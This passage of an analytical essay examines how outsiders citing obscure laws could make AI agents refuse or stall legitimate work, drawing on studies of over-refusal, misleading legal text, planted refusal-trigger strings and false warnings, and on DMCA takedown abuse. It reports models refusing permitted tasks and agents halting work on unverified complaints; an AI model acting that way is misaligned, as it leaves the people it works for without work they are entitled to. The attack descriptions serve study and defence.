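The agent could also refer the question to a lawyer. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. An hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than the 120 dollars the association collects in a month, while the landlord's email was free and he can send another next week. If he keeps sending them, the treasurer may start approving everything without reading it. OpenAI warns that needless confirmations in general can lead to this habit, which here would also weaken the agent's response to a real legal problem.

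Reporting is the least likely outcome, at least with OpenAI's models. The Spec forbids a model from enforcing laws or morality on its own initiative, and gives whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI may refer cases to the police after human review, but only for an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A bank could still instruct its own agent to flag unlicensed collections to its compliance staff, because the agent would then be following its principal's instructions. A model that would never report the association to the city might still refuse to print its leaflets, which could harm the association more than the city's twenty-five-dollar fine.

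### Other senders and other agents

An agent may be wary of the landlord, who has an obvious motive and no evidence beyond his own word. A competitor might be more persuasive, such as a company that sells advice to tenants and wants the association's members as customers. It probably knows the rules of its own trade and may have obtained the licence. If so, it can truthfully complain that it obeys the ordinance and the association doesn't, which looks like an ordinary request for fair treatment.

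A letter from the city clerk would be even harder to ignore. OpenAI's rules treat both the letter and the landlord's email as outside text with no authority over the model, but the letter is much stronger evidence because the clerk's office administers the ordinance and the letter makes enforcement more likely. An agent that had discounted the ordinance as no longer enforced would have to reconsider, even if the clerk had singled out this association only for annoying the mayor. Agents therefore have the most reason to give way when the party citing the law is the one with the most power to abuse it.

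These people can write to the print shop's agent instead of the association's own. The treasurer can explain the situation to the association's agent or replace it, but the print shop's agent works for the shop. The shop loses very little if its agent turns away an order for two hundred leaflets, so even a small risk of being accused of helping to break the law is enough to make refusal the easier choice. The association can at least find another printer.

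It would be worse for the association to lose its bank account. The ordinance covers collecting money, so a nervous bank's agent might suspend the account that receives the dues, and the association would struggle to open another within ten days. A web host's agent could also take down the page with the meeting notice. Shurat HaDin exploited the same weakness when it warned the companies that the Gaza flotilla depended on. These scenarios assume that businesses let their agents act on a complaint without asking a person, which a careful bank might not allow.

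Sending a citation to several agents can make it much more likely that at least one stops work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a citation has a 70% chance of getting past each of the four hurdles that come before an agent's response. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.7^4, or about 24%, so an email to one agent usually fails. If the landlord writes to the agents of the association, the printer, the bank and the web host, and each responds independently, the chance that at least one stops work is 1 − 0.76^4, or about 67%. In practice the responses would not be independent. The same company's model might run all four agents, and then a citation that worked on one would probably work on the others.

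### Going to the developer

The landlord could also complain to the company that made the model. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access to its systems. Losing access would stop every task the agent does, even those unrelated to leaflets or dues. OpenAI promises clear review processes, so a complaint about a 1931 licensing ordinance would presumably fail.

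A government can also legally require a developer to build a restriction into its models. The models would then have no occasion to doubt the restriction, as they might if a stranger cited a law in an email. OpenAI says its models should comply with local law where it deploys them locally, with two limits. Compliance must be consistent with the company's "red-line" principles, which rule out using its models for persecution or for eroding participation in civic processes. And if a local law forces a model to omit information, the model must tell the user what kind of information it omitted and why. The association might argue that a tenants' meeting is a small civic process, but OpenAI would decide whether to accept that argument.

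*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, favours something like a requirement to show that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it for high-stakes uses. This would give governments another way to make AI systems refuse or stall, because whoever writes the test decides which laws it covers. A fair-minded regulator would presumably concentrate on serious crimes, but a hostile one could add licensing rules for associations.

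An order to a developer is poorly suited to targeting one association, because it normally affects every user in the jurisdiction. It works better against a whole type of group. If the only people who collect small sums from their neighbours are tenants' groups that the government dislikes, a neutrally worded rule on such collections will affect only them.

### How easily a search finds something

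The landlord had to find the ordinance before he could cite it, and he was almost bound to find something. Suppose that 5,000 provisions of federal, state and city law might bear on a small association, and that each has a 0.1% chance of arguably applying to something it does. Then each has a 99.9% chance of not applying. If the provisions are independent of one another, the chance that none of the 5,000 applies is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one does is

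1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

On average, the landlord would find five. He would have a 50% chance of finding at least one after checking 693 provisions, and a 95% chance after checking 2,995.

Treating the provisions as independent is a simplification, because laws overlap, and an association that falls outside one licensing rule will probably fall outside similar ones. In an extreme case, if the 5,000 provisions came in 500 groups of ten near-copies that apply together or not at all, the chance of finding at least one that applies would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The 0.1% figure is also a guess, and it is probably too low for an organisation that employs people, rents rooms and handles money, because each of those activities brings its own rules.

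Jackson's prosecutor had a staff to search the law books for him. One person working full time, at five minutes per provision, would need about ten weeks to review all 5,000. A language model could do it far more quickly and then repeat the search for other targets.

### What the result proves

A search that nearly always succeeds is poor evidence against anyone. Suppose that 5% of associations are guilty of something serious, such as stealing the dues. Suppose also that a search always turns up a violation by those associations, and turns one up 99.3% of the time for the others. Among 10,000 associations, the search succeeds against all 500 serious offenders and against about 9,435 of the remaining 9,500. An agent that learns only that the search succeeded should put the chance of serious wrongdoing at

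0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.993) ≈ 5.03%.

It was 5% before the landlord wrote.

The result would be very different if the landlord had suspected theft and checked only for that. Suppose this check flags 80% of serious offenders and 1% of everyone else. The same 5% chance that someone is a serious offender would then rise to about 81% after a flag. A similar problem arises in science when a researcher tests hundreds of hypotheses and publishes the one that worked, because the published result looks the same as one from a single honest test. The agent sees one email about one ordinance and can't tell how many other laws the landlord looked at first.

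Under these assumptions, a failed search would completely clear the association of serious wrongdoing, since the search never fails against a serious offender. But the landlord would have no reason to send an email about a failed search.

### Why "more likely than not" doesn't help

An agent that refuses only when a violation is more likely than not could still stop collecting the dues. Its test is whether this task breaks the ordinance of 1931. The ordinance covers dues fairly plainly and the association has no licence, so the agent might reasonably put the chance of a violation at 90%. The 5.03% figure can also be right, because it is the chance that the association is guilty of something serious, not the chance that it is breaking this ordinance.

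A higher threshold for refusing helps somewhat. If the agent refuses only when a violation is more likely than not, and three in ten arguable violations meet that standard, each provision has a 0.03% chance of stopping it. A search of all 5,000 provisions then has a 78% chance of finding at least one that does. If the agent refuses only when it is 95% sure of a violation, and one in ten arguable violations is that clear, the chance of finding one falls to 39%.

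But the landlord will send the clearest violation he finds, and technical violations tend to be the clearest, because it is easy to check whether a licence exists. Serious wrongdoing is often much harder to prove. A treasurer who steals the dues will have an innocent explanation for the missing money, and the agent might be only 70% sure that she is lying. If the agent refuses only when it is at least 95% sure of a violation, it would keep making payments for her but refuse to collect dues for an honest treasurer without a licence.

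## What experiments show about models under legal and rule-based pressure

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a hostile outsider cites a real but neglected law to a working AI agent, but researchers have tested parts of the tactic. Some have measured whether models will help people get around bad rules, others have measured whether misleading legal text changes a model's answers, and a few have planted text to see if it makes an agent stop working. These studies used different models and tasks, so multiplying their figures would not give the chance that a citation gets through all five steps to a refusal.

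### Refusing to help people break bad rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Seth Lazar tested whether models refuse to help people break rules that don't deserve obedience. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 short messages in which a user describes a rule and asks how to get round it. In 209 messages, the rule is sound and officials apply it fairly. In the others, the rule's maker had no right to make it, its content is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks removed cases where the injustice was debatable or where a model would have a separate good reason to refuse, such as a request to forge a document.

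Pattison and colleagues sent the messages to models from seven families, in 18 configurations, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade the replies. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the grades and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5.4 about whether the tested model had helped.

The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about defective rules and 95.8% of the requests about sound rules, a difference of about 20 percentage points. "Declined" here includes long, sympathetic replies that suggest seeing a lawyer, because the user still can't do what they asked about. For a tenants' association with a meeting in ten days, such a reply would be nearly as bad as an outright refusal.

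Some of the requests needed knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat an alarm, and a model might reasonably refuse those regardless of how it assessed the rule. With those requests excluded, the models still refused 59.6% of requests about defective rules, compared with 92.9% of requests about sound ones.

The models often discussed what was wrong with the rule and then declined anyway. They discussed the defect in 57.5% of the cases that had one, and in 56.5% of the refusals in those cases. The human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 graded this too generously, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, explaining to an agent that a law is obsolete may not rescue a task, because the agent may accept the explanation and still refuse.

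The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Helped when the rule was defective | Helped when the rule was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Citing a law would probably affect Grok 4 the least, but Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to break sound rules. It was more permissive than the other models but no better at telling sound rules from defective ones. All five versions of GPT-5.4 were too restrictive, helping with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about defective rules, and extra reasoning made no real difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at separating the two kinds of rule. On requests that needed no dangerous knowledge, it helped with 64.3% when the rule was defective and 4.3% when it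 was sound. So a model can respect sound rules without refusing every request to break a defective one, at least when the defects are obvious.

The cases include the kinds of rule that matter most for selective citation. In one type, officials enforce a rule only against certain people, such as a street vendor who is fined while dozens of others on the block trade without permits. Other types involve someone singled out for inspections, a jaywalking law that police have ignored for decades, and a rule whose original purpose has disappeared. *Blind Refusal* gives results only for the four broad groups of defect. Its figures for the 18 configurations average to a help rate of about 24% for unfair application, which covers selective enforcement and long-ignored laws, and about 24% for problems with a rule's content, which covers obsolete rules. But the unfair-application group also contains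 retroactive rules and rules that nobody could comply with, so the rate for selective enforcement alone could be quite different. That rate could be calculated from the data, which are online.

These cases don't test the tactic, because none of them includes a hostile party. The users bring up the rule themselves and ask for help evading it. That resembles the treasurer's message on Tuesday, when she knew about the ordinance and told the agent to print the leaflets anyway, rather than her message on Monday, when she only ordered leaflets.

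Many of the users also want help with something more alarming than leaflets, such as disabling a truck's GPS tracker or creating shadow patient records in a hospital system, so the refusal rates may overstate how often models would refuse in ordinary office work. On the other hand, the checks kept only obviously unjust rules, and a model might defer more readily to a rule that isn't obviously unjust, such as a licensing ordinance with a twenty-five-dollar fine. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

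The models were also only chatting, without tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often eight models refused harmful requests in conversation and when they had tools to carry them out. All eight refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, and the models that refused most in conversation did not reliably refuse most with tools. The drop might be smaller or larger for requests that merely break a silly rule, but it is a good reason not to treat 75.4% as the rate at which agents would refuse.

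### Misleading legal text

The landlord's email works only if the agent concludes that the ordinance applies. Two studies have tested how easily legal text can lead a model to a wrong conclusion.

For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. Seven models answered the questions with no documents, with the genuine documents, and with documents the researchers had altered. The altered documents changed details such as dates, exceptions or which provision took priority, and pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading.

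Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly with no documents, 97.5% with genuine ones and 14.0% with altered ones. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the altered documents drew the model towards particular wrong answers, including on questions it could have answered from memory. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B fell from 92.5% to 13.4%. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B fell from 88.4% with genuine documents to 35.7% when only a fifth of the text was altered.

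Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist misleading authority less than smaller ones, but their results support this broader claim less well. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, scored best with altered documents, at 31.8%, but it also made the least use of genuine ones. Seven models from several companies are weak evidence of a trend.

The weakness looks more like a general tendency to trust whatever documents are supplied than a problem specific to law. In a parallel test on medical questions with altered notes, five of the seven models scored below 20%, and only the two GPT-OSS models did much better than they had in law. The researchers, however, think the weakness is worse in law than in medicine.

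That habit would help the landlord even though his ordinance is genuine. He can supply the ordinance and leave out the court decisions that void half of it, which misleads in much the same way as deleting an exception. But the models in the experiment could not look anything up. An agent with a search tool might find the omitted decisions if it searched for related cases.

The results on obsolete laws are slightly more encouraging. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the genuine documents, it correctly answered 95.3% of the questions about one act making another obsolete. But in those cases the model could read both acts, whereas a neglected ordinance has usually lost its force only in practice, so no later act records the change.

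Who makes a legal claim can matter more than the legal text. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked them to pick the right offence from four similar ones. In one condition, they added the statute for a wrong offence and said the model could refer to it. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 47.1% for a Chinese version of Llama 3, but only from 67.1% to 62.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.9% to 82.4% for Farui, a Chinese model specialised in law.

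In another condition, the researchers added a sentence saying that someone thought the defendant had committed an offence other than the correct one. Farui's accuracy fell to 74.3% when that person was a school pupil and to 55.5% when it was a judge. An irrelevant statute had little effect on Farui, the best legal model of the five, but a judge's unsupported opinion lowered its accuracy substantially. Almost anyone's opinion had a large effect on Llama 3, whose accuracy fell to 42.3% for the pupil and 37.9% for the judge.

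If agents behave like Farui, a letter from the city clerk would be much more effective than the landlord's email, even if both cite the same ordinance. Some deference to authority is reasonable, since a judge's opinion is normally good evidence about the law, but the models were wrong to follow that opinion over the facts they were given.

Hu and colleagues also tested remedies against a related attack that added features of the wrong offence to the case. Giving the models the most relevant statute usually helped, but asking them to reason step by step through the elements of the crime made little difference. All of these models are old, and GPT-3.5 in particular is a poor guide to how a current agent would behave, so the contrast between a statute and a judge is probably more useful than the exact numbers.

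### Mentioning the law to an agent

A model that gives a different answer in a legal quiz may not act differently when carrying out a task. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on ordinary commercial tasks that required choosing a picture for a web page, a T-shirt or a pitch deck. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half belonged to a commercial photo library. The two kinds looked alike, so the agent could tell them apart reliably only by opening the information stored with each file.

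Gemini 3 Pro chose a copyrighted picture in 39.6% of runs when simply asked for a web page, and in 10.0% when the request included a reminder to respect copyright. All eleven models improved with the reminder. It had an even larger effect on human volunteers without legal training, whose rate on the same task fell from 35.7% to zero.

When a request told the agent not to worry about licences, the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose more copyrighted pictures. But all seven proprietary models chose fewer than they did when the request didn't mention licences. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 38.3% to 19.6% on the web page task. Hui and colleagues suggest that bringing up copyright may make these models more careful. If so, the landlord could have some effect just by raising the subject of licences, even if the treasurer then told the agent to ignore it.

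Part of the explanation may be that the agents weren't considering copyright. Hui and colleagues read 100 runs in which an agent chose a copyrighted picture, and in about 45% of them the agent had never opened the file information. A reminder prompts the agent to check. An agent ordering leaflets presumably wouldn't look up licensing rules from 1931 either, so the landlord's email might have its effect mainly by prompting the agent to look for them.

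But these agents still completed more than 98% of the tasks, because they could always switch to a lawful picture. The tenants' association has no substitute if the ordinance covers every leaflet it might hand out. *Copyright-Bench* therefore shows that agents will change what they do when someone raises the law, but not whether they will abandon a task. Copyright is also well known and often enforced, and the agent's own user gave the reminder.

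Some evidence points the other way. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models harmless-sounding requests that an agent could carry out either legally or illegally under EU law, in areas such as data protection and consumer rights. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3% of trials and the worst in 38.1%. Adding the text of the relevant EU law and an order to comply to Gemini's standing instructions made a negligible difference.

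This is the same Gemini 2.5 Flash whose answers got much worse when Molfetta and colleagues altered its documents. Legal text greatly changed what it said about the law but hardly changed what it did. The result for its actions is uncertain, because the sample was small and in the worst category only about 30% of trials produced an action that the researchers could grade. The form of the legal text may also matter, since a long extract from a regulation leaves the agent to work out what to do, whereas a reminder like "respect copyright" is short and clear. The landlord's email seems closer to the short reminder, because it names the missing licence and tells the agent to stop.

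The penalty could matter as well. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested twelve models that had to follow a regulation while under pressure to break it, and found that stating a penalty can lower compliance, because the agent may start to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule. On that evidence, mentioning the twenty-five-dollar fine might work against the landlord and help the treasurer get her leaflets. This would be an awkward defence, since an agent that prints the leaflets because the fine is small is reasoning like an AI henchman.

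In the same study, compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, and these would presumably be the easiest to obstruct. Financial incentives and pressure from managers led to large compliance failures across the twelve models. A determined treasurer may therefore be able to get many agents to disregard the ordinance, and a dishonest one could get them to disregard more important laws.

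### Planting text that makes a model stop

Security researchers have long studied how a model's caution can be used against its users. In 2024, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* showed that a planted string of about 30 characters could make Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, block over 97% of legitimate requests. In another attack, the researchers retrained a ChatGPT model on 20 examples of harmless requests being refused, and it then refused 78% of requests. These attacks required access to the user's software or the model's training, while the landlord only has to send an email.

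Defenders have since used the same idea against attacking AI agents. Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching hackers, planted short texts in a cloud computing system where an attacking agent would read them, to try to trigger the agent's safety training. In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) reports 152 attacks by agents running on five leading models. The planted texts cut the share of attacks that gained administrator control from 57% to 5%, and the share of complete takeovers, in which the agent also secured a way to stay in the system, from 36% to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the five, gained administrator control in 93% of its attacks without the texts and in none with them.

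A few words from a party with no authority over a capable agent can therefore stop it in the middle of a long task. That was a good outcome here because the agents were breaking into a computer system, which a model with any safety training already had strong reasons to refuse. An agent doing an ordinary task, such as ordering leaflets, may be much harder to stop. Cox adds that the security company Socket has found strings written specifically to trigger refusals, so attackers outside the laboratory have had the same idea.

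The closest study to the landlord's case is *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (November 2026). It put false warnings into content that agents had little reason to trust and measured whether the agents then held back from legitimate actions. Such warnings can often deter agents, and telling an agent to be cautious above all can make the problem worse. The effect varied a lot between models and with the wording of the warning.

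Having the agents check a warning's source and verify the warning helped them finish more of their tasks. But this defence was limited when the attacker could forge the evidence, and it wouldn't help against the landlord, whose warning is true.

Newer models may be less affected by this kind of text. *Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026) gave agents questions that their search tool couldn't answer. Normally the tool returned irrelevant passages, and the agents often made up an answer. When the tool instead returned a refusal with an explanation, three of the agents (two Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. For Anthropic's newer Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%.

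This fits the idea that the newer models give more weight to their instructions than to text from elsewhere, which would make them harder for the landlord to obstruct. But it isn't quite reassuring, because the refusal was correct and the agents should have heeded it. An agent that ignores both good and bad warnings has the same fault as Grok 4. A search tool's refusal also has no legal force, so Opus 5.5 might respond quite differently to a statute.

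### The missing experiment

These studies do not test the central case, in which someone hostile cites a real, obscure and selectively chosen law to an agent doing work that appears lawful. Testing this would not be especially difficult.

Researchers could build a few hundred simulated organisations, such as tenants' associations, cafés and small charities. Each would have an AI agent with an inbox, files, a budget and a task that it normally completes before a deadline. For each organisation, lawyers would pick a real provision that is still in force and arguably covers the task, but that officials rarely enforce. The agent could search a copy of the relevant law and public records. A simulated treasurer would answer questions only on Sundays, so waiting for an answer would leave the agent less time before the deadline.

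The agent would then receive one of five things:

1. No message at all.
2. A complaint from the landlord that mentions no law, such as one about noise.
3. An email from the landlord citing the neglected law.
4. The same email citing a law that doesn't exist.
5. An email from the landlord truthfully reporting something serious, such as a leaflet that publishes a resident's medical records.

The most important comparison is between the complaint about noise and the email citing the neglected law, because it separates the effect of the law from the effect of getting an angry email. The invented law tests whether the agent checks that a cited law exists. The serious report is included for the same reason *Blind Refusal* included sound rules as well as defective ones. Without it, an agent that ignored every email would get a perfect score.

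To study selectivity, the researchers would let half the agents discover that a dozen similar groups do the same thing and that the landlord has complained about none of them. They could separately vary whether public records show how rarely officials enforce the law. If neither fact changes what the agent does, it is considering only the law's text. They should also vary whether the same citation comes from the association's own accountant or the city clerk, and whether it goes to the association's agent or the printer's.

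Counting only refusals would miss much of the harm. If an agent asks a sensible question on Monday and gets its answer the following Sunday, it hasn't refused anything, but the meeting may have passed by then. The researchers should also record whether the leaflets went out on time, how long the agent waited, whether it told the treasurer about the email, and whether it stopped any unrelated work.

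The number of runs is manageable. Suppose that 5% of tasks fail after the complaint about noise, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% after the legal citation, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 137

runs for each message, or 685 per model for all five. Each variation in the sender or the records would add more. The runs should cover many different organisations and laws, because repeating one scenario 137 times would mostly show how the agent handles that scenario. The scenarios also have to be believable. *Blind Refusal* screened out cases so contrived that a model might recognise them as a test, and a landlord quoting a law from 1931 could easily look contrived.

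To bring the experiment closer to a real attack, a second AI system should play the landlord in some runs, with the whole city code to search and a copy of the agent to practise on. Having lawyers choose a typical neglected law would measure the effect of a typical citation, but an attacker would look for the most effective one and could try dozens on a private copy of the same model before sending anything. If typical citations stopped 10% of tasks and citations the attacker had tested first stopped 60%, the danger would lie mainly in the attacker's freedom to choose, and tests with typical citations would badly understate it.

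## Copyright takedowns as a precedent for legal denial-of-service

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website's server with requests until it has no capacity left for real visitors. The attacker doesn't have to break in. The attack works because a request takes almost no effort to send but uses up some of the server's capacity. A few requests can be enough if each one takes a lot of computing to answer, such as a search through an online shop's entire catalogue.

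Legal denial-of-service means stopping or slowing someone's work by raising legal claims that take more time or money to answer than to make. The landlord who emails an old ordinance to a tenants' association spends five minutes on it, but the treasurer may need a lawyer to answer him. The tactic works better than flooding a website with fake traffic, because the website gains nothing by turning away its real visitors, while a company that receives a legal claim can often end the trouble at once by giving the claimant what he wants. If somebody else bears the loss, complying is cheaper and safer for the company than finding out whether the claim is valid.

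Copyright takedown is the best-documented system of this kind. Since 1998, American copyright owners have been able to get material off the internet by sending a short notice to the company that hosts or links to it, and researchers can read millions of those notices.

### From notice to restoration

The takedown rules are in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 protects online services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright, provided the services cooperate with copyright owners. Suppose a small theatre posts a recording of its play on a video site, and a rival company wants the recording removed.

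The rival sends the site a notice that must identify the copyrighted work and the recording, give contact details and a signature, and state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law authorises the recording. The rival swears under penalty of perjury only that it is entitled to act for the copyright owner, not that the recording infringes anything.

The site must then remove the recording "expeditiously" to keep its legal protection, even though no court has reviewed the claim. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, responding to a notice is always voluntary. But a site that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed. A site that removes the recording in good faith and follows the remaining steps is also not liable to the theatre for removing it, even if the recording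 was lawful.

The site must promptly tell the theatre about the removal. The theatre can reply with a counter-notice, giving its name, address and telephone number and agreeing that a federal court may hear the dispute. It must also swear under penalty of perjury that it believes the removal was a mistake, although its accuser did not have to swear to the substance of its own claim.

The site forwards the counter-notice to the rival and must restore the recording ten to fourteen business days later, unless the rival sues first. That is at least two weeks, and the play may have closed by then. John McCain's presidential campaign ran into this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its commercials shortly before the election (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, 2016).

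The rival could also ask a search engine to remove its link to the theatre's page. The theatre would have even less protection there, because the duty to notify users and accept counter-notices covers only material that a service stores for them. If the rival keeps sending notices to the video site, the theatre could also lose its account. Section 512 requires services to close the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances, and most services count each notice as a strike, although a notice is only an accusation. One provider told Urban and colleagues that it stops users from posting after a second notice.

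### The penalty for a false notice

Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay for the resulting damage, including legal fees. But it is hard to prove that the sender of a takedown notice knew the claim was false.

In February 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her two young children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant in Universal Music's legal department, who searched YouTube for Prince's songs every day, put it on a takedown list of more than 200 videos, and YouTube removed it in June. Lenz sent a counter-notice within two days, but Universal objected that she had not properly acknowledged the penalty of perjury. With help from a lawyer who worked for free, she sent a second counter-notice and got her video back in mid-July, about six weeks after YouTube told her it had been removed.

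Lenz sued Universal under section 512(f), arguing that the company should have considered whether her video was fair use, a use of copyrighted work that the law allows without the owner's permission. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But an owner who sincerely believes a video isn't fair use meets the standard, even if that belief is unreasonable. The judges wrote that they were "in no position to dispute the copyright holder's belief" in such a case. The test for sham litigation, by contrast, starts with whether a reasonable litigant could expect to win.

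Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. Universal admitted that it had not considered fair use, so in his view it knew that it had no basis for its statement. The majority left the question to a jury, more than eight years after the takedown. It allowed Lenz to seek nominal damages without proving a financial loss, but a nominal award is unlikely to deter a record company.

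A few plaintiffs have won more. *A 512(f) Case Leads to a Rare Damages Award*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, describes a company that sold playpens mainly through Facebook and Instagram. False notices cut it off from its customers during the 2019 holiday season, and a court awarded it $317,000 in lost profits and $52,000 in fees and costs. Goldman calls this one of the biggest awards ever made under section 512(f). In a smaller case reported by the law firm Finnegan, a group called Straight Pride UK had used notices against a blog post. The court awarded $960 for the blogger's lost time, $1,860 for the hosting company's staff time and $22,264 in legal fees. Both plaintiffs won by default because the senders didn't defend themselves.

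### How often the notices are wrong

For their 2016 study, Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. They also checked notices from Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. In six months of 2013, the archive took in more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them to Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand.

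In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted page plainly didn't contain the work named in the notice, which suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes over the six months. For example, a British music industry body trying to protect the singer Usher asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher*. An agent for the television company HBO confused its series *Girls* with another company's *New Girl*.

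A larger share, 28.4%, raised clear questions about whether the request was valid. The most common problem was that the notice didn't properly identify the work or where to find the copy. About 7% of all requests raised a possible fair use defence. These were doubts rather than proven errors, and over two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing and file-search sites, where much of the material probably was pirated. But the researchers assumed a request was sound if the page had disappeared before anyone could check it, which happened in 26% of cases, so the true error rate could be higher.

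A separate sample of requests to Google's image search came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% of those requests were questionable. One woman had sent more than half of them, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without her requests, the figure was 36.8%.

The interviews help explain why bad notices succeed. Nearly every service described people who deliberately used notices to harass competitors, settle personal quarrels or silence critics. Most services said they took material down when they were unsure, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One provider with a careful review board described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company".

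This caution makes financial sense. If a video earns its host ten cents, a one-in-a-million chance of having to pay the $150,000 maximum costs the host fifteen cents on average, so the host is better off removing the video. Paying someone to check the claim would cost far more than the video earns.

Users seldom contested takedowns. Only one of the services and copyright owners in the study received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none. The services thought users knew little about copyright and were afraid of being sued by a large company. A counter-notice also gives the user's address to the accuser. One service knew of allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had filed complaints about their former wives' pictures to find out where the women lived.

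But some services did resist. Those with loyal communities and a manageable number of notices were more willing to reject a bad one or ask the sender to withdraw it, partly because their business depended on their users' goodwill. Most of the services in the study still had people review the notices, and several checked notices from first-time senders more closely. So deference seems to weaken when the company deciding has something to lose by complying.

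The volume has grown much larger since then. Google Search handled about 5 billion requests in 2025, or 160 a second, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* (2025). Google removed about 54% of the links and blocked in advance another 35% that weren't in its index. Microsoft reports that Bing accepted 99.71% of the nearly 255 million links named in copyright requests between January and June 2026. By mid-2025 the archive that Urban and colleagues used held about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion links, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*.

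Microsoft's high acceptance rate doesn't prove that it approves notices blindly. Most notices may be correct, and its figures cover only requests that met the formal requirements. If the 4.2% rate of plain mismatches from 2013 still held, Google would have received about 210 million mistaken requests in 2025. This is only a rough illustration, because senders and their software have changed a great deal since 2013.

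### Google's suit over fake notices

In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, in a federal court in California. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), the men appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and they wanted to remove competing shops from Google's search results. The *Complaint* alleges that they opened at least 65 Google accounts and used them to send thousands of fraudulent takedown notices against more than 117,000 web pages. Google suspected that their notices against another half a million pages were also fraudulent.

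The notices were crude. The men claimed at various times to represent Amazon, NBC News, the Los Angeles Lakers, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk. Claiming to act for Musk, they objected to a T-shirt that said "Pharmacy Technician". In the space for a company name, they sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". For one of their invented American companies, they gave the address of a family house in Albuquerque, whose owner had never heard of the company. In November 2022, an account that Google linked to Nguyen posted a YouTube video on how to use fake complaints to reach the top of Google's results in three minutes.

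Many of the notices worked anyway. Google used both human reviewers and software, but it received requests to remove more than 600 million links a year and often had to take the sender's word. It acknowledged that a fraudulent notice that contains everything section 512 requires often has the same effect as a genuine one.

The company harmed most spent tens of millions of dollars a year on Google's search advertising. Between August and December 2022, the men targeted more than 35,000 of its pages. Its traffic dropped during the holiday season, and the company and its sellers lost more than $5 million in revenue. Google estimated its own loss at $2 million to $3 million. Google eventually restored all the pages, but only after shoppers had gone elsewhere.

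Google sued under section 512(f), and for breach of its terms of service and interference with its advertising contracts. The men never responded. A magistrate judge turned down Google's first request for a default judgment but recommended granting the second. By then Google was no longer seeking money, only an end to the abuse, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

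On 27 September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). The court permanently barred the men from sending Google false copyright notices, opening Google accounts, and using Google's products to promote their websites or harm anyone else.

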